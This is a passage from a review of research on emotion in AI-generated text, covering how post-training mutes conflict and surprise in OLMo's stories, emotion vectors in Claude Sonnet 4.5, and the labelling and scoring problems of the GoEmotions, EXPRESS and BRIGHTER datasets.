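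| After reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 13.0% | 20.7% | 45.1% |

The finished model wrote half as many sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity as the human authors did, and its share of neutral sentences was 16 percentage points higher. Fine-tuning removed most of the conflict, preference training halved the surprise and curiosity, and reinforcement learning changed little.

Preference training accounts for most of the gap between the model and the human authors. The combined share was about 4 points below the human level before preference training and 19 points below it afterwards. Since the prompt stayed the same, this is the study's best evidence that a particular stage of training reduces emotion in stories.

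The base model's figures are harder to trust. Li and colleagues suggest that it wrote so much conflict because emotional genres are common on the web. That should raise the share of conflict in all three collections, but the share was close to the human level in the other two (12.2% compared with 11.2% for Tell Me a Story, and 9.7% compared with 9.9% for StoryStar). The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. The researchers used a setting that makes word choices more random than usual, so some of the base model's text may have broken down into run-on sentences that the classifier handled badly.

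Li and colleagues also write that the finished model ended up more muted than human writing, and further from it than the base model had been. This is true only of neutral sentences, and the difference is small. The base model was 15.5 points too low and the finished model was 16.4 points too high. For conflict, the finished model was closer to human writing, at 12.3 points too low, than the base model, at 26.7 points too high.

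### Other stories and other emotions

The gaps were smaller for the two less literary collections. The combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was 26.5% in the human text from Tell Me a Story and 19.5% in the finished model's continuations, compared with 23.2% and 17.3% for StoryStar. The model's share stayed between 17% and 21% in all three collections, although the human shares ranged from 23% to 41% and the instructions asked it to keep each story's tone. The gap was largest for *The New Yorker* mainly because its human text had the highest share, so the smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that the model wrote the other stories better.

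Some emotions became more common in the *New Yorker* continuations. Fear and nervousness rose from 8.0% of sentences in the human text to 10.3% in the finished model's, and sadness and related feelings rose from 8.6% to 10.9%. For StoryStar, the finished model's share of neutral sentences almost exactly matched the human share, so other emotions had replaced the missing conflict and surprise. A broader count for *The New Yorker*, which adds fear, sadness and lively positive emotions such as joy, still fell from 62.5% to 45.9%.

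In one story from Tell Me a Story, a painter wakes up after a strange experience in which a room from a painting seemed to become real. The base model continues the story by writing that "something was terribly wrong", while the finished model has the painter sit up with creaking joints, feeling "strangely refreshed". Conflict, surprise and curiosity make up 17% of the finished model's sentences here, compared with 49% of the human author's. The researchers picked this example to illustrate their results, so it doesn't show how common such a contrast is.

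Li and colleagues point out that *The New Yorker* has the strictest editing of the three collections and also the most conflict and surprise. This is a good reply to the suggestion that post-training might simply cut melodrama, as a good editor would, though it relies on one magazine's taste. They didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

Other measures of stories mostly give similar results. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) tests how well a language model can predict a story's ending, assuming that tense stories are harder to predict. Stories by top models had the lowest tension of any collection tested. However, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Harel-Canada and colleagues that found no significant difference between GPT-4's stories and highly rated human ones in empathy or emotional engagement.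 Readers may therefore not mind when a story scores low on a computed measure of tension.

Li and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of three other models, and the combined share fell after post-training in all three, as it had in OLMo. For *New Yorker* stories, it fell from 67.6% to 38.9% in Qwen2.5 32B, from 68.4% to 35.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55.1% to 32.8% in Gemma 3 12B. It also fell in the other two collections. Unlike OLMo, which ended up clearly below the human level, these models ended up close to it for *The New Yorker* and above it for the other collections. Llama's share for Tell Me a Story was 55.9%, more than twice the human share.

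### Errors in the emotion labels

The classifier learned from sentences of literary prose that GPT-5.5 had labelled. Three people also labelled 1,000 of these sentences, and they agreed with GPT-5.5 fairly well (kappa 0.68). This figure validates the labels the classifier learned from, although Li and colleagues cite it as validation of the classifier itself. When they tested the classifier on another 1,000 sentences, it put 66% in the same broad group as GPT-5.5. It found only 52% of the sentences GPT-5.5 had labelled as conflict and 53% of those labelled as surprise or curiosity.

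Errors like these can make a difference look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of human sentences and 20% of a model's sentences are tense, and the classifier misses half of the tense sentences in both. It will label 20% and 10% as tense, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 10. When Li and colleagues simulated their classifier's errors, a true gap of about 20 points shrank to 10.3. They conclude that the errors can't have created the gap they found, and that the real gap is probably larger.

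That conclusion holds only if the classifier makes the same errors on human and machine writing. Suppose instead that 40% of the sentences are tense in both, but the classifier misses half of them in human text and three quarters in the model's text. It will again label 20% of the human sentences and 10% of the model's as tense, although there is no real difference.

The researchers didn't test the classifier on text written by models, and it could well be less accurate on it. In Alsadhan's study of tweets, a classifier trained on human writing did far worse on tweets by models, although the instructions given to the models probably explain part of that drop. The comparison before and after preference training is more reliable because a model wrote both sets of text, but the model's style also changed, which could still affect the classifier's results.

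### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic looked for the effects of post-training inside a model rather than in its writing. To find how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, the researchers first had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. It wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion's name or any direct synonym.

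They then recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, from the 50th token of each story onwards. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion's stories − average activation across all the emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns in emotionally neutral dialogues, since those patterns were unlikely to represent emotion.

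The resulting vectors matched emotions in other text, and strengthening a vector made the model write with more of the corresponding emotion. The vectors' layout also resembled how people rate emotions. Across 45 emotions with human ratings, position along the main axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second axis correlated with arousal at 0.66.

To measure the effect of post-training, Anthropic gave the base model and the finished model the same prompts, many of them emotionally charged. The researchers scored, from −1 to 1, how closely each model's activations just before the assistant's reply matched the emotion vectors.

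| Emotion concept | Base model | Finished model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Anxious | −0.012 | 0.003 | +0.014 |
| Calm | 0.007 | 0.011 | +0.004 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

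Quiet, inward emotions such as "reflective" became more active, while lively ones, both pleasant and unpleasant, became less active. Anthropic describes the result as a "more measured, contemplative stance". But "calm" hardly changed, while "anxious", "upset" and "distressed" rose, so "sombre" may describe the result better than "calm".

The change also shows in the replies. When a user calls the model practically perfect, the base model replies that it is flattered and then mentions its limitations, while the finished model replies that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". The shift was very similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts (correlation 0.90), so it looks like a general change of tone rather than a specific response to upsetting messages.

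Post-training changed these patterns without replacing them. The base and post-trained models' activations correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for charged ones. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar arrangement of emotions in a model without post-training. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), post-training made emotions easier to tell apart inside Llama 8B but harder inside Gemma 9B.

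Claude wrote the stories for this experiment after post-training, and the researchers found the intended emotions in the sample they read. This finding, together with the earlier results on writing in a requested emotion, suggests that post-training mainly changes which emotions a model expresses by default, without removing its ability to express the others.

Claude's changes partly resemble OLMo's. OLMo's finished stories had less conflict than the human originals but slightly more fear and sadness, and Claude became less spiteful but sadder and more anxious. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Anthropic measured Claude just before it responded as an assistant, not while it wrote fiction.

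### More emotional words in edited essays

Models can also add emotional language. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise essays that 86 university students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021. The researchers counted emotional words using a lexicon that lists words with the emotions people associate with them. The models' general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive words, 17% to 53% more words associated with trust and 24% to 38% more negative words. When the students revised their own essays, the counts in most categories changed by less than 5%.

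This doesn't contradict the findings on stories, because a text can have many emotional words without much emotion. "The benefits of this technology outweigh its dangers" contains both positive and negative words, but a reader would probably call it neutral. The models also made the essays more formal, using 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Adjectives are much more likely than pronouns to be on a list of emotional words, so this change of style alone could raise the counts of both positive and negative words.

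A more formal style can weaken the emotion in a text about strong feelings. In an example from *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a model revises a young person's account of a breakup and changes "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying". A count of emotional words would be the same for both versions, but the revised one sounds less like someone in tears.

Valence and arousal also help explain the difference. The survey of story generation cites research by Tian and colleagues in which models' stories were more pleasant and less intense than human ones. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that characters in models' science fiction had more positive relationships than those in human stories. A model can therefore add pleasant words while removing the conflict that makes a story tense. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) found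 that models' rewrites of doctors' answers were also more supportive and less confrontational than the originals.

But less intense text isn't always more positive. In OLMo's finished *New Yorker* continuations, 5.6% of sentences were warm, compared with 6.4% in the human text. Post-training made Claude's emotional profile less pleasant. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1's rewrites of argumentative texts were slightly less positive on average than the originals. Whether text becomes more or less positive seems to depend on the model and the task.

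### Possible causes

OLMo's results link the loss of surprise and curiosity to preference training, but each training stage combines many influences. Li and colleagues didn't vary the training data or the rewards, so they can't tell which caused the loss. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the least likely cause, because it lowered the combined share by only about one point.

One proposed cause is that raters tend to favour the more typical of two answers, so preference training makes typical answers more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "typicality bias" as a reason post-trained models give less varied answers. If raters find a restrained sentence more typical than an outburst, the same bias could also mute emotion.

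There is good evidence that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and preference training reduced it. After fine-tuning, OLMo's five continuations of the same opening varied 17% less in style than the base model's, and after preference training they varied 63% less than the base model's.

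Preference data can also introduce specific clichés. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Elara, "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". The words are uncommon in published fiction and pretraining data but appear in preference data that all four models probably shared. Such stories were rare even among the stories used in post-training, so a small part of the data can evidently have a large effect.

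None of this research tested whether raters prefer muted emotion. Human taste can't be the whole explanation for OLMo, because language models produced or judged much of Olmo 3's preference data. Those models may have learned human tastes in training, or they may have biases of their own. *Spoiler Alert* found that model judges rated low-quality AI stories above professional human fiction, even though the AI stories had less tension. Preference data from such judges could plausibly make a model's stories flatter, but this hasn't been tested.

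Rewards may favour positive language more directly. Developers often use a reward model, a separate model that learns from preferences, to score answers during training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that emotionally positive words tended to score higher when ten reward models scored individual words. However, the prompt asked for the "greatest thing ever", so positive words were also better answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model would score a sad scene in a story.

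Some positivity may also come from pretraining. When Marks and Vollberg asked a base version of Llama 3.1 405B how winning and losing money would feel, it rated gains as more intense than equal losses, as did most of the post-trained models. They call this result preliminary, and it concerns feelings about money rather than stories.

Developers might also deliberately train assistants to have a calm manner. Anthropic suggests that post-training steered Claude away from both flattering enthusiasm and defensive hostility, but it didn't test which part of the training had this effect. The best evidence that such training would work comes from Gemma, where training on a small set of preference pairs almost eliminated extreme frustration. Soligo and colleagues found that this training also reduced signs of negative emotion in the model's internal activity. Adding reassuring messages to the prompt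 was less effective, and 10.5% of Gemma's replies to impossible puzzles still showed high frustration.

The Gemma experiment shows that preference training can make a model calmer, but it doesn't show that this happened to OLMo. Its training pairs rewarded calm replies to puzzles, and the researchers didn't measure the effect on fiction. Among the proposed causes, preference training as a stage has direct evidence from stories. The evidence on raters' taste for the familiar concerns only the loss of variety. For deliberately training a model to be calm, there is evidence only that it could reduce intense emotion in stories.

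### Attempts to restore variety and tension

Most remedies are meant to make the model's answers more varied. In verbalised sampling, the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This makes less typical answers available without further training. Other methods change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours good but rare answers when choosing preference pairs, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

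Simpler methods seem to help less. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), telling models what to avoid and making their word choices more random did little to make their stories more diverse.

More variety wouldn't necessarily bring back strong emotion, since a hundred different stories could all be mild. The method in *Spoiler Alert* is meant to increase tension instead. Before writing, the model makes a detailed plan for what each part of the story should do, what to hide from the reader and how to build suspense. This relies on the model being able to write a tense story from clear directions, which fits the evidence that it can express strong emotion on request.

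Li and colleagues suggest adding more literary fiction to the preference data, or using reward models that judge a story by the standards of its genre. They haven't tested either idea. Gemma's outbursts over number puzzles show why developers wouldn't want to reward intense emotion everywhere, so the training would have to distinguish a character's anger from the assistant's own tone.

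## Labels from onlookers and from writers: GoEmotions and EXPRESS

Language models learn most of what they know about emotional language from unlabelled text, but classifiers, fine-tuned models and test scores depend on labels from onlookers or from the writers themselves. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had onlookers label 58,000 short Reddit comments with 27 emotions. The classifier that detected less conflict and surprise in OLMo's stories uses these categories. Shu and colleagues built EXPRESS to test whether models can guess a writer's own emotion word. It contains about 33,700 longer Reddit posts and needs no onlookers, because the writers' own emotion words serve as the labels.

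### How much labels still add

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared zero-shot models, which get instructions but no labelled examples, with fine-tuned models, which are trained further on labelled examples of the task. The comparison used ten collections of social media posts in five languages, and every system had to choose between joy, sadness, anger and fear. The fine-tuned systems were encoders, small models that assign a text to a category instead of writing a reply.

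The three best zero-shot systems, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had an average macro-F1 about 0.01 below that of an encoder fine-tuned on the same collection. The tests couldn't rule out a gap of 0.04 to 0.05. So for four broad emotions, training on labels now adds little on average.

Results varied widely between collections. The zero-shot systems led by 0.13 to 0.16 on BRIGHTER, a multilingual collection, but trailed by 0.17 to 0.22 on GoEmotions. GoEmotions is the largest of the ten, so the encoders had more examples to learn from. Its labels also follow rules that a zero-shot model isn't shown. Piccolo and colleagues reduced its 27 emotions to four using the official grouping, which counts every positive emotion as joy and disapproval as a kind of anger. A zero-shot model has no basis for labelling a polite "I disagree" as anger, but an encoder can learn to do so from the examples.

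The zero-shot systems also beat encoders fine-tuned on a different collection, by 0.08 to 0.15. Much of what an encoder learns from labels is evidently specific to one set of texts and annotators. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) finds that the same emotion label can mean different things in different collections. A high score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect patterns specific to one collection more than a better grasp of emotion.

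Labels still help with finer judgements. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, rated the intensity of emotions better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did zero-shot. Zero-shot models also struggle with longer lists of emotions. In *Quantifying the Affective Gap*, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 emotions to choose from, and all three were right 38% to 40% of the time. Claude's macro-F1 was 0.16 and Gemini's was 0.36, so Claude probably did much worse on the less common emotions.

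A few labelled examples in the prompt can partly replace fine-tuning. *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on dialogue. The models did best on scenes performed by actors when given both the preceding lines and some labelled examples, while for dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, the preceding lines helped most. Even the best results were clearly worse than those of specially trained systems. Corrupting the set of labels hurt performance far more than reordering the examples, so examples may help partly by showing a model which answers are available.

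### How people labelled GoEmotions

GoEmotions comments are 3 to 30 tokens long. Demszky and colleagues removed many offensive comments and used a preliminary classifier to stop common emotions from dominating the collection. They chose the 27 emotions partly by trial, dropping boredom, calmness and a few others that annotators rarely selected or couldn't agree on.

The annotators were 82 native English speakers from India. They saw each comment on its own, without its author or the community it came from, and marked the emotions they thought the writer had expressed. They were to choose "neutral" if they weren't sure of any emotion, so that label covers both comments without emotion and comments whose emotion was unclear to the annotator.

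Three people labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no two of the first three chose the same label. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but at least three did so for only 31%. Kappa averaged 0.29 across the 27 emotions and exceeded 0.4 for only four. The table shows some of the emotions, with the F1 of BERT, an early encoder fine-tuned on the labels.

| Emotion | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Fine-tuned BERT (F1) |
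|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Love | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Amusement | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Fear | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Relief | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Realisation | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Grief | 0.10 | 0.00 |

People and BERT both did best when a word such as "thanks" or "lol" indicated the emotion. Grief has few such words, and a stranger may need to know what came before to notice it. Grief is also rare. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 39 training comments labeled only as grief, compared with 12,823 labeled only as neutral. BERT's macro-F1 across all categories was 0.46.

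To merge the annotators' answers, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one person had chosen, then removed the 7% of comments that had no label left. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives an example of what this can do. The comment is "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Its five annotators answered:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
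- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

Only approval appears twice, so under this rule it becomes the comment's only label. A model that answered "relief" would be marked wrong, although relief is at least as natural a reading. Demszky and colleagues published every annotator's answers, so other researchers can study the disagreements.

### Mistakes in the labels

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, had its own workers check 1,000 of the comments and found strong errors in 308 (The Next Web, July 2022). Many of the errors involve slang, sarcasm or missing context. The collection labels "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. In another comment, someone's "traps" hide the sun. To understand it, a reader has to know that the comment comes from a bodybuilding forum and that "traps" are the trapezius muscles.

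Surge AI blames the lack of context and the annotators' unfamiliarity with American slang and politics. Demszky and colleagues cite research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions in largely the same way. This is somewhat reassuring about how the annotators understood emotion, but it doesn't show that they would understand American humor.

The 31% is only a rough estimate. Surge AI was advertising a rival service and doesn't report how often its own checkers agreed with each other. *Bad Labels*, an independent look at the collection, also found clearly wrong labels with little effort but gives no error rate.

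The comment about September supports several readings, so annotators can reasonably disagree about it. Labeling the comment about cold McDonald's as love is probably a mistake, because hardly anyone who noticed the sarcasm would choose that label. Agreement scores can't distinguish mistakes from reasonable disagreements, and they can miss a mistake entirely, since three annotators who all overlook the sarcasm may agree perfectly.

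Mistakes that annotators share also give fine-tuned models an advantage. If 30 of 100 labels are wrong, a model that classifies every comment correctly scores 70%. A fine-tuned model that reproduces half of the annotators' mistakes and classifies every other comment correctly scores 85%. This could explain part of the encoders' large lead on GoEmotions.

Correcting the labels might show how large that part is, but the one attempt here was too small. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, a language model revised the labels of comments that the researchers had flagged as suspicious. It changed the labels of 31 training comments in GoEmotions, and scores rose slightly. A similar revision of BRIGHTER lowered scores.

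### Scoring a divided opinion

Suppose three annotators label a sarcastic comment as amusement and two label it as annoyance. GoEmotions would keep both labels, but many studies keep only the most common one. If 100 comments with the same split are scored by that label, a model that always answers "amusement" gets 100%, while a model that answers "amusement" for 60 comments and "annoyance" for 40 gets only 60%. The second model's answers nevertheless describe the annotators' opinions better.

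Scoring against a randomly chosen annotator's answer doesn't solve this. The first model would match that annotator 60% of the time, and the second 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model does best by always giving the most popular answer.

Researchers can instead compare the model's proportions with the annotators'. One measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the two sides have no label in common. If *p* stands for the annotators' proportions, *q* for the model's and *m* for the average of the two, then

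JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The model that reproduces the 60/40 split scores a perfect 0. For the model that always answers "amusement", *p* is (0.6, 0.4), *q* is (1, 0) and *m* is (0.8, 0.2), so its score is 0.24.

### Are models unsure where people disagree?

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. The annotators had fully agreed on a quarter of the comments, partly agreed on half and shared no label on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B labelled each comment 40 times, at four levels of randomness. A model's proportion for each emotion was the share of its answers that included that emotion.

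The researchers measured how divided the answers were using entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and about 0.97 for a 60/40 split. The correlation between the annotators' entropy and a model's was 0.20 to 0.24, so the models' answers were only slightly more divided on comments that divided people. RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on GoEmotions, reached 0.47. Its proportions were also closer to the annotators', with an average divergence of 0.30, compared with 0.45 to 0.59 for the other models.

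Much of that gap has little to do with uncertainty. When the annotators all agreed, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, while the zero-shot models' still ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. GPT, Claude and Llama overused "disapproval" by 16 to 27 percentage points compared with people. Qwen overused "neutral" by 16 points. It had the lowest divergence of the zero-shot models, which the researchers attribute to its cautious labelling rather than to a better match with human judgement.

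The zero-shot models did best on the kind of emotion that BERT also labelled well. Across comments, their "gratitude" labels correlated with the annotators' at 0.63 to 0.76, but their "realisation" labels did so at only 0.06 to 0.18.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that closing the gap requires fine-tuning on similar data, not larger models. Their results don't show that larger models would fail to close it, because all four zero-shot models are small. RoBERTa may also have been trained on many of the 2,000 comments, because the researchers drew them from the whole collection and don't mention excluding its training set.

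Even an ideal model might not reach a high correlation, since three to five annotators give only a rough idea of how much people in general would disagree. The researchers also point out that asking one model 40 times is not like asking 40 people, who differ in their experiences and culture.

### Training on everyone's answers

A model can also learn from the annotators' disagreements directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B write a probability for each emotion and trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

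reward = disagreement × (1 − distance).

The table shows the results on GoEmotions. Distance is the difference between the model's probabilities and the annotators' proportions. Disagreement is the entropy of the annotators' labels, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Distance from annotators | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.681 | 0.345 |
| Most common label only | 0.542 | 0.591 |
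| Full proportions, not weighted by disagreement | 0.449 | 0.544 |
| Full proportions, weighted by disagreement | 0.465 | 0.589 |

With the weighting, training on the full proportions brought the model closer to the annotators and barely lowered macro-F1. Training on either kind of label raised macro-F1 above zero-shot. These results come from one small model, which is still far from the annotators.

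Wu and colleagues intend the weighting to make the model learn more from comments that divide people, but under their formulas it should have very little effect. The training method compares several of the model's answers to the same comment and divides the differences in reward by how spread out the rewards are. All of those answers have the same weight, so it scales the differences and the spread equally and cancels out. The exception is a comment on which everyone agreed, which has a weight of 0 and so gives the model no useful signal. The difference between the last two rows may therefore come from ignoring unanimous comments, or from chance.

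### Models as annotators

Human labels are expensive and imperfect, so researchers increasingly have models label texts, as GPT-5.5 did for the classifier of OLMo's stories. The comparison of writers' and onlookers' labels for 729 social media posts gives some support for this. Li and colleagues found that the models did better than people because they identified more of the emotions that writers had reported. The models' recall averaged 0.50, compared with 0.29 for people of the writer's age group, gender and race. The models' labels were right about as often as people's, with a precision of 0.38 for both.

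Inoshita and colleagues advise first testing a model on each emotion, then having people check its output for any emotion where its correlation with human annotators is below 0.3. For GPT-5.4-mini, that would include 16 of the 28 categories. However, a low correlation with GoEmotions' annotators doesn't always mean the model is wrong. For example, a model that interprets "daaaaaamn girl!" correctly will disagree with annotators who labeled it as anger.

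*Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) explores using GPT-4 to support human annotators instead of replacing them. A model could explain slang that an annotator doesn't know. But annotators might accept its suggestions too readily, which would make their labels look more consistent while hiding real differences of opinion.

### Hiding the writer's own word

To build EXPRESS, Shu and colleagues searched Reddit for phrases such as "I feel", "I am" or "feeling" followed closely by one of 271 emotion words. They used rules to exclude phrases such as "I feel he was sad", where the emotion is someone else's, and also reviewed posts by hand. They then replaced each self-reported emotion word with a blank.

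The final collection contains 251 of the words, which fill about 52,600 blanks. The posts average 259 words, compared with 13 for GoEmotions comments, so a model has much more context. But the task is harder, because the model must produce the word without a list of options.

The method finds only the feelings that people name, and some of the words are hardly emotions. "Tired" is the fifth most common hidden word, and "stuck" and "weak" are among the top 60.

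Shu and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier:

- seven chat models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and three sizes of Gemma 2
- three sizes of Flan-T5, an older model from Google
- four small encoders: RoBERTa, Longformer and a version of each with extra training on mental health text

### How often models found the word

Zero-shot, the models gave the exact word for between 5.1% and 31.8% of the blanks. RoBERTa scored highest, with only 125 million parameters, and GPT-4o was just behind at 31.3%. RoBERTa's developers trained it to fill in blanks in ordinary text, so it is good at predicting which word people tend to use. It probably doesn't understand people's troubles as well as GPT-4o does, so the exact-word score evidently depends a good deal on knowing how people usually word things.

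To give partial credit, the researchers assigned each word a profile of ten yes-or-no values, based mainly on an existing lexicon. Eight values record whether people associate the word with each of Plutchik's basic emotions, and two record whether it is positive or negative. Suppose the writer's word is linked to fear and negative sentiment, while the model's word is linked to fear, sadness and negative sentiment. Two of the model's three links are right and none is missing, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. GPT-4o matched the whole profile for 38.8% of the blanks, and its average F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for random profiles.

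This scoring counts some near-synonyms as mismatches. In the paper's list of common profile mismatches by three of the best chat models, the most frequent is "grateful" for "thankful", and "afraid" for "scared" also appears. In the post about the film role, the hidden word is "afraid", but the writer later uses "scared", which the rules missed because the writer left out "I". A model that answered "scared" would match neither the hidden word nor, according to that list, its full profile.

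The scoring may also contain errors. Shu and colleagues give "angry" and "furious" as an example of two words with the same profile, yet the list of mismatches includes "angry" for "furious".

Labelled examples helped here too, with GPT-4o's exact-word score rising to 36.4% when the prompt included four similar posts and their answers. Asking the chat models to think step by step lowered their average from 21% to 17%. Part of the drop came from wrongly formatted answers, since the Gemma models' share of valid answers fell from 99.9% to 76%. But Sun and colleagues also found that models named emotions less accurately after writing out how a person had judged an event.

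On a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o scored about 35% whether it saw a short section of each post or the whole post, which was about 1,000 words longer on average.

### Does a missed word show a misunderstanding?

In 19 of the 20 most common mismatches on the list, the model's word occurs more often in EXPRESS than the writer's word. The models guessed "angry" for "furious", "excited" for "thrilled", and "frustrated" for "irritated", "impatient" and "disheartened". Shu and colleagues note that the models often reduced the intensity of the emotion. That may be a real weakness, but the most common word is usually the best guess when several fit a blank.

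The same habit could make a chatbot sound less perceptive. Someone who feels disheartened has begun to lose hope, while someone who is impatient wants things to move faster. If a chatbot tells both that they sound frustrated, neither is likely to feel well understood.

To find out whether the models' wrong answers were reasonable, three experts with doctorates in psychology compared GPT-4o's word with the writer's in 213 posts. The researchers used GPT-4o's most successful prompt and chose only posts where the two words had different profiles. The experts didn't know which word was the writer's. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89, and judged both equally suitable in 5. In the other 22, all three experts gave different answers.

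A difference of 97 to 89 could easily be chance, so the experts had no clear preference. They also often disagreed with each other (kappa was only 0.21). When they chose the writer's word, it was most often because it fitted other words in the post. They were more likely to prefer the model's word for being more specific. In one post, someone asks whether they are a bad friend for feeling a certain way about being replaced by a new friend. The writer's word was "upset" and GPT-4o's was "jealous".

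Even an answer with the opposite valence can make sense. One writer, whose sister survived an ectopic pregnancy, feels [hidden word] "but also livid" about what might have happened under her state's new abortion ban. The hidden word is "sad", and GPT-4o answered "relieved". The writer has just explained that the sister is fine, and "but" suggests a contrast with anger, so "relieved" fits at least as well.

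If the 213 posts are typical of GPT-4o's mismatches, about half of those mismatches are at least as plausible as the writer's own word. Together with the 43.6% of blanks where GPT-4o matched the full profile with the same prompt, that would make about 70% of its answers reasonable, well above its exact-word score of 36.4%.

However, the experts are onlookers too, so they can judge whether a word fits the post but not whether the writer felt that way. The person worried about their friend might accept "jealous" as the better word or reject it as unfair. A better test would show writers the model's word and ask whether it also described how they felt.

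EXPRESS also has no human score, because the researchers didn't ask people to fill in the blanks. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that a person might be unable to guess some of the words without more context. People did worse than models in the comparison by Li and colleagues, so human readers might not do much better than GPT-4o on EXPRESS.

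## BRIGHTER: emotion recognition in 28 languages

GoEmotions and EXPRESS are both in English, like most collections of labelled emotional text. Muhammad and colleagues built BRIGHTER mainly to supply labels for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few labelled examples for models to learn from. It contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, ranging from English and German to Yoruba (a major language of Nigeria) and Emakhuwa (spoken in northern Mozambique).

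Emotional text is hard to find in some languages, so the sources vary. The German texts come from Reddit and the Yoruba texts from news sites. For Algerian Arabic, a native speaker translated *La Grande Maison*, a French novel by Mohammed Dib. For Hindi and Marathi, annotators wrote most of the sentences on topics such as family.

Fluent speakers labelled the texts. For English, the team recruited 122 annotators through a crowdwork platform. Such platforms have few speakers of low-resource languages, so the team recruited annotators for those languages directly. Most of the African languages had only three annotators each.

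### From ratings to labels

The annotators rated how strongly each text conveyed joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the average rating is above 0.5. A text can therefore have several labels, and a text with none counts as neutral.

Suppose five people rate the anger in a complaint about a late bus:

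| Ratings | People who marked anger | Average | Does anger count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 0.6 | No |

If only three people rate the complaint and two of them give anger a 1, the average is 0.67 and the text gets the anger label. Two people who notice slight anger are enough in Yoruba, which had three annotators per text, but not in Chinese, which had five, so the same label can mean slightly different things in different languages.

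To check reliability, the researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and found that both halves gave the same result at least 60% of the time. This measure doesn't correct for chance, and two halves will easily match on an emotion that hardly any of the texts convey.

### Scores by language

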